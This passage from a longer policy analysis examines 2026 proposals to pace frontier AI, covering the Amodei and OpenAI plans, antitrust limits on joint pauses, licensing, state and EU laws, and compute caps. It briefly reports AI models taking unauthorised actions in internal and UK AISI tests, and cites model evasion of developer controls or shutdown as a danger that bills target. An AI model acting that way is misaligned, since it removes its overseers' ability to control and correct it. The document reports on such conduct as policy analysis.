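Amodei then asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five elements he wants in a law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training, release or internal use. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. An agency would also set capability thresholds that no developer could cross without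 corresponding improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on compute, but he did not say where to set them.

Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Both proposals include that condition, but they differ on who would enforce it.

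| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | A government agency, under a law | AI developers, through common standards |
| How to measure capability | Left to the agency | Perplexity, alongside other tests |
| What a company must show | Safety has improved as much as capability | Adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor the model |
| Who checks | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | Not specified |
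| What happens to a violator | Regulators can block the model | Not specified |

Anthropic and OpenAI have roughly exchanged positions since June, when Anthropic proposed coordination among companies and OpenAI replied that governments should decide. In November Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", while Altman and Brockman gave government no specific role. Their silence does not amount to opposition. In a post the same day, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, but he did not say how society would enforce its decision.

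OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, is also hard to use as a common standard. It reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI calculates its published figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

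Neither proposal would directly reduce spending, since a company held at a capability threshold could keep buying chips for other uses.

### What the companies did meanwhile

OpenAI slowed some of its own work after the Hugging Face breach. It paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman say this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

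Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The change is consistent with a fear of losing a race.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. It now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei presents these measures as experiments,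 not permanent commitments. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* notes that he announced them two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, the biggest in history.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's racing model from the previous section implies a smaller loss. If one of three tied companies fell six weeks behind, its chance of winning would drop from 33% to about 31%. That figure is only a rough estimate because it depends on Gan's assumed value for a head start.

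Google kept releasing models. It released four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, who chairs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but he did not announce a delay of his own.

The pauses had no visible effect on spending. Capital spending at the four biggest spenders still rose steeply in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI paused twice. Companies order capacity so far ahead that a few weeks without training could hardly have changed the total.

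### Why a private pause could be illegal

If several AI companies signed an agreement to slow down together, they could break US antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

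Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They treat a narrow group as illegal per se, whatever the justification, including price-fixing and agreements simply to produce less. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to produce less, because the companies would agree not to develop or release products.

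The legal danger depends on how the companies design the pause, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. He considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the developer has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

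- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk under Section 1, because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.
- The companies formally agree to pause together. A court could declare this illegal per se.

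A pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish violations. These steps would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ethics code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not excuse a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar claim if they argued that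 the race between them makes AI unsafe.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. By the end of September 2026, there was already a lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

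### Is the antitrust risk overstated?

Several current and former antitrust officials doubt that the companies need special treatment. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, also thought existing law sufficient and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Both views are reported in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also said that his company had worked on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

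These objections are strongest when companies only want to share safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warning competitors about a dangerous flaw in a model is similar. The 2014 policy does not settle whether competitors may coordinate their release dates, investment in training or pace of development.

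David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that even an agreement to restrain development can be lawful. He says preventing a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which competitors may accept a restriction they reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. For example, AI companies could develop safety tests together and agree not to release a model until it passes them.

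The lawyer John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have weakened their position by talking so much about slowing down. They could have presented joint safety work as the aim and delayed releases as a consequence. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both his view and Lawrence's. Lawrence's argument seems plausible for a delay tied to a particular test, but much weaker for a general limit on progress, because such a limit is not a by-product of any joint project.

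Companies that cooperate on safety can also agree to limit it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could face a similar charge if they agreed on a maximum amount of safety work rather than a minimum.

### Legal ways to coordinate

Competitors may lobby together for a law that would restrain them all. The Supreme Court recognised this antitrust immunity, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, in the 1960s. It covers a joint campaign for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, but it probably would not cover a joint halt in development meant to put pressure on Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, DC, had refused new cases until the city raised their fees.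 The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though the lawyers were seeking legislation. AI companies could argue that their case differs because the lawyers wanted higher pay for themselves.

A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The reply, called a business review letter, states only how the department currently intends to act. A judge in a private lawsuit may find the letter persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Companies have little general guidance either. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

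The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. This could help companies that do safety research together, but the act generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's separate research, as a pause would.

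The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that act within an approved agreement can use it to defend themselves against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas an AI pause would hold back production, so the government would have to argue that slower AI development serves national defence. The government also couldn't force a company to join.

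Congress could remove more of the uncertainty by exempting a coordinated slowdown from antitrust law. An agency can explain how it interprets an existing exemption, but it can't create a new one. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption of this kind, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an exemption at the same time. He thought the combination would protect them from new competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, favours narrower protection, modelled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research.

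An antitrust exemption would only permit the companies to agree. Congress could instead order every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of capability. Companies that obeyed would not be conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term.

### Why permission would not be enough

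The models in the previous section suggest that even if Congress granted the exemption and the companies signed an agreement, each company would be tempted to cheat unless its rivals could find out quickly.

Competitors can see the models a company releases, but not its training runs or the models it uses only internally. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Evaluators inside each company could help, but the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

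Detection would also have to lead to a penalty. The companies could write fines into their contract, but a company might willingly pay one if cheating gave it a decisive lead. A lawsuit to enforce the contract could take years, while the leading American companies are usually only months apart. The disputed model would probably be obsolete by the time a court ruled.

A voluntary agreement would not bind companies that stayed out of it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the September call for a slowdown. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct unsafe models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. If Meta or Google did not slow down, the companies that had agreed to do so would have to fall behind or abandon the agreement.

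An earlier appeal for voluntary restraint came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

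## How would licensing and mandatory pauses work?

A company that needs a licence has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a product, whereas most companies may sell a product until a regulator shows that it is dangerous. A mandatory pause goes further and forbids an activity until a set date or until a condition is met. Both rules restrict models rather than spending itself, so their effect on spending depends on when they apply.

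### One model's path to a licence

Suppose a frontier company plans a 90-day training run on chips that cost $10 million a day, or $900 million in all. Under a full licensing regime, similar to the ones for aircraft and drugs, the model would go through seven steps:

1. Notice: the company tells the authority how much compute it will use and when it wants to start. If the authority has 30 days to object, training starts up to 30 days late.
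2. Risk assessment: the company sets out what the model might be able to do, how staff will monitor it, and how they will protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
3. Outside testing: government or licensed testers examine the trained model for dangerous capabilities.
4. Decision: the authority approves the model, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
5. Conditions: the authority may allow sales only to vetted customers, or forbid the company to use the model in AI research for a time.
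6. Appeal: the company asks a court to overturn a refusal or a condition.
7. Withdrawal: the authority suspends or cancels the licence if a danger comes to light after release.

During the first two steps, the company has not yet spent the $900 million, so a wait only delays that spending. Its total spending may not fall even during the wait, because it can use the same chips for experiments or for serving customers. If it has no other use for them, 30 idle days cost it $300 million.

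A company that is refused a license before training can still spend the $900 million on something else. If it is refused after testing, it has lost that money and the sales it expected, and every month of an appeal delays those sales further. Withdrawal of a license is likely to cost the most, because by then the company has probably ordered computing capacity to serve the model's customers and will owe its cloud suppliers whether or not it has a product to sell.

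The authority must choose whether to decide before or after a model is trained. It learns most from testing the trained model, but by then the company has paid for the training and has the strongest reasons to press for approval. Deciding before training could prevent the spending, but the authority would have to rely on the planned compute and the company's own forecast.

### What existing law allows

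None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States expressly lets a government stop a training run.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to licensing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as systemic risks. Developers of models classified this way must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

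Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU or make the developer withdraw it. However, the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so a company can still train a model that the Commission keeps out of the EU.

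California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report dangerous incidents. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

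| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
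| Can the government block a release? | Yes, within the EU | No | No |
| Can it stop a training run? | No | No | No |

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of the same month provides for developers to share their models with the government voluntarily, so it gives officials no power to refuse permission.

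In June the federal government nevertheless forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, which were already in use, for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Federal officials can't enforce state laws and the executive order is voluntary, so they must have relied on some other power or on pressure. A company might reasonably prefer a licensing law with known procedures. In November Amodei asked for a government power to block models and for a defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

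### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic and its chief executive put forward three versions of a federal law in 2026, and they differ on the most important points.

In June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release. Amodei thought harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to adopt them yet.

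Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Developers would issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

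The draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated in October was narrower, allowing the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, lists a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's controls as the dangers that would count. The list no longer included automated AI research.

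The procedure in the October draft was also more favourable to developers. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. In an ordinary licensing regime, it is the company that has to go to court, to overturn a refusal. No other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

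In his November essay, Amodei reversed much of this. He now supports a power to block training and internal use. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause, even if they have obeyed the new rules.

| | Anthropic, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei, November | Sanders–Casar bill, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or capability that has outrun safety | Superintelligence banned; other advanced AI paused until rules exist |
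| Who decides | The government, after independent testing | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators, through a defined process | A new cabinet-level agency |
| Activities it can block | Release | Release and use | Training, internal use and release | Development and release |

Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, liked the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He says the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported and that it contained few of the essay's ideas, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei has promised to make the legislation outlined in his essay one of his top priorities, but the essay is not a bill, so the October draft remains the better guide to what Anthropic has asked Congress to pass.

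### How much would a 60- to 90-day wait slow things down?

The most original part of Amodei's November plan is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successor. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

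Research would continue during the 60-to-90-day wait because engineers could keep using the previous model, but they would lose the extra speed of the new one. A 90-day wait would set the company back 72 days if the new model made research five times as fast as the previous model did, and 15 days if it made research 20% faster.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker. On those figures, a 90-day ban that removed all of AI's contribution to the speedup would set Anthropic back by about 36 days. A ban on only the newest model would set it back less. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

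Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. The arithmetic supports him for models like today's. It also supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod, because the same wait holds back more progress as AI takes over more of the research. People would have time to study the new model in either case.

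The rule would be hard to enforce. A company could claim that work to make models more capable was safety research, since the two overlap. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's 14-day wait, and adds that nobody outside the company saw the original start date of the training run it says it postponed. A legal duty to give notice before training would solve this problem by putting the planned date on record. To check whether work was safety research, a regulator would need people inside the company who could see how researchers were using the model.

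The wait would not reduce spending, because the company's chips would keep running. Strict capability thresholds under Amodei's plan could prevent a training run from starting. He mentions CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, as an agency that could set them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

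The bill defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition could be broader than the bill's drafters intend. Amodei already describes AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". If a court found that existing models met the definition, the ban would cover products people use now. The second definition is closer to the danger that worries the bill's supporters, but nobody can directly test whether a model could overthrow a government.

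The new agency would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier models at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who tried to break or evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the company.

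The pause has no fixed length. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it was working within about three months, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. An AI agency would have to recruit scarce specialists and write rules for a field without settled standards, and any delay would lengthen the pause. Opponents of AI development would therefore have a reason to keep the agency from finishing this work, while AI companies would have a reason to hurry it.

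A mandatory pause would disrupt spending the most of all these proposals. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If two thirds of that went on training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, a six-month pause would affect about $13 billion of chip time. Anthropic would still have to pay for much of it under its existing contracts. It could use some of the chips to serve more customers, but it would have little reason to order more chips until it knew when the pause would end.

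### Other federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in the summer of 2026, would set up stricter federal oversight than Anthropic's October draft, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock also considers the Anthropic draft weaker.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, resembles a licence more closely. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

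All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, though President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### Can anyone tell which models are dangerous?

A licence is useful only if the test for granting it is reliable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

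Even when a test finds alarming behaviour, someone has to decide how much of it is unacceptable. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded models taking unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker. An AI regulator would have no record to show whether that 8% rate in tests means a serious danger in use, whereas an aircraft regulator can compare a failure rate with decades of accident data.

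One reply is to begin with rough rules and improve them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived, but also that research on AI risk could take decades to mature. He wanted companies to try provisional safety commitments and revise them often. By June 2026 Amodei thought the main risks were clear enough for binding rules, provided that the government's blocking power covered only those risks. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that if nobody works out good enforcement methods now, politicians will turn to flawed ones later.

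A government could base its threshold on compute alone, which a company knows before it starts training, and so avoid judging capability. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger, since OpenAI used less of it to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. A compute threshold works better for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which to ban.

Westover and Sheffield's objection also applies to the stricter proposals. An agency that can't tell whether a model is dangerous would also struggle to tell whether it is superintelligent. A pause on all advanced development postpones the problem, but the agency would need reliable tests before it could end the pause safely.

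### Could an agency keep up?

Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe, according to Amodei, who wants it sped up for medicines that AI helps discover. Frontier companies release new models every few months, so a licensing review that took even one year would often end after the model was obsolete.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If applications are then approved by default, an understaffed agency will let through models it has not examined. Refusing them by default would turn a backlog into a pause without any vote to impose one.

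Amodei proposes that the government license private testers, who could hire faster and pay more than an agency. But if developers choose and pay those testers, the testers have a reason to be lenient. The assignment system in Anthropic's June framework would reduce that incentive. The October draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Companies can also file required paperwork that reveals little. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He suspects that a determined company could easily game any required risk report.

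Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has the opposite worry, that the agency would have too much power. He objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This concern is serious, given that the government suspended Anthropic's models in June. Judicial review and a fixed list of risks would limit abuse of this power, but each would also slow its legitimate use.

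### Models used only inside the company

Most existing law applies only when a model is released, so it misses models that a company keeps for itself. The EU exempts development before a model reaches the market, which leaves the Commission little power over a model that is never marketed. California's SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

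The gap matters more if companies keep their best models for internal use. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies held unreleased models far more capable than anything they sold. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the internal use of one of its latest models. A licence that applied only at release would not have affected that decision.

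Amodei's November plan addresses this gap, because its risk assessments and evaluators also cover training and internal use. The evaluators would work much as bank supervisors do. Without them, a ban on internal use would depend on the company reporting itself. Companies have not yet given evaluators full access.

### The burden on small developers

Paying for tests and lawyers would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, as Amodei's plan does. Le Pogam thinks the exemption makes the problem worse, because the largest companies would write rules that later protected them from would-be competitors.

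Compute thresholds already exempt most developers. If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $14 million and one of 10^26 FLOP roughly $140 million. A company that can afford the larger run can probably afford to have the model tested. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more likely to cover smaller developers, and it will cover more of them as computing gets cheaper unless the Commission raises it.

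Revenue thresholds protect small companies better but leave a larger gap. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no sales could train a model as powerful as Anthropic's and still escape most of SB 53's duties. A licensing law meant to prevent catastrophe would have to cover that company, because the danger comes from the model regardless of its developer's size.

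## How would limits on computing power work?

An authority that limits compute only has to count chips or arithmetic operations, whereas a licensing authority has to judge how dangerous a model is. Some of the counting can also be done before the model exists.

Chips are also much harder to copy or hide than software. A trained model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Training it can take tens of thousands of chips running for months, each drawing about a kilowatt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that very few firms can supply those chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.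 With these firms' cooperation, governments could track each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

### Measuring a training run

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a model with a simple formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips perform one multiplication and one addition per parameter. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the thresholds in the California and New York laws.

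An inspector who can't see the model's design can estimate the same figure from the hardware. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 40,000 of them would take 87 days to reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If a company kept that many chips busy for three months but reported a much smaller run, the inspector would have reason to question the report.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the inspector has to count only the active ones when applying the formula. The formula also leaves out later stages of training in which the model generates text and learns from rewards.

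Running a finished model also takes a great deal of compute. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) conservatively estimate, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day, that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer its users, as much as several training runs like the one above. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing rules based on compute thresholds, found that all of them impose duties according to training compute, not inference compute.

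### A cap on each training run

The simplest limit forbids any training run above a fixed number of FLOP. The caps in proposed international agreements range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The example run would use 120 times the lowest cap and fall well within the highest.

A fixed cap weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years a run at the cap produces a model that would originally have taken nine times the compute. To hold capability steady, the government would have to divide the cap by three each year. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and to about 4 × 10^23 after five. At the chip prices used in the previous section, a run at that five-year cap costs about $600,000, so the government would by then be policing universities and small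 start-ups.

A developer can also get better results from a model below the cap by letting it compute for longer on each question. The philosopher Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on where this extra computing takes place. If it happens when customers use the model, the developer pays for it again with every question. If it happens inside the company, as part of a more complex training programme, it can improve the next model. A cap that counted only the first stage of training would miss the extra computing in both cases.

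A cap on the compute used in each training run would leave total capital spending roughly unchanged. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and a company that had to shrink them could use the chips for experiments or to serve customers. Over time it might have less reason to build the very largest clusters, but it can also use those for inference.

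The government could instead limit the total compute that a company uses for research in a year. That would cover experiments and abandoned models, and it would avoid disputes about where one run ends and the next begins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has suggested a similar measure for deciding which companies frontier AI rules should cover. It would apply the rules to any company whose annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold, because rules tied to a single model's training compute may become outdated quickly.

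### Required shares of compute

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an AI Futures Project proposal from August 2026, suggests a different kind of limit. Frontier companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research and everything else. A company with a million chips could use at most 50,000 of them to improve its models.

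Anthropic would have to reorganise completely to comply. Paying and free users together accounted for at most 34% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so it would have to double their share and fit most of its own work into the last 5%.

Auditors with extensive access to each company would check how it divided its chips and whether it had published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really safety research, which is often unclear, because a company that used the 25% to make its models more capable would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

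Gan's model of a single developer gives a rough idea of the delay. If the share of compute used for capability research fell from 50% to 5%, progress would at first slow to 32% (√0.1) of its previous pace. The 18-month period in Gan's scenario would lengthen to 33 months if total compute doubled every six months, and to 57 months if it stayed constant.

The gap between those two figures comes from the growth in chips. If the company's compute doubles every six months, 5% of it after 20 months would equal 50% of it at the start. A limit set as a share of compute therefore loosens as the company buys more chips, even if nobody discovers a better training method. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives another reason to expect a smaller effect. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up most of its chips falls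 behind by fewer steps than the size of the cut suggests.

Lifland and colleagues want the government to correct for this by measuring capability directly. It could track a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, including some private tests that companies can't prepare for, and raise the required shares if models improved too fast. A fixed cap on training runs wouldn't adjust in this way. But the government would have to measure unreleased models too, and a company that expects tighter limits when its model scores well has a reason to want a low score.

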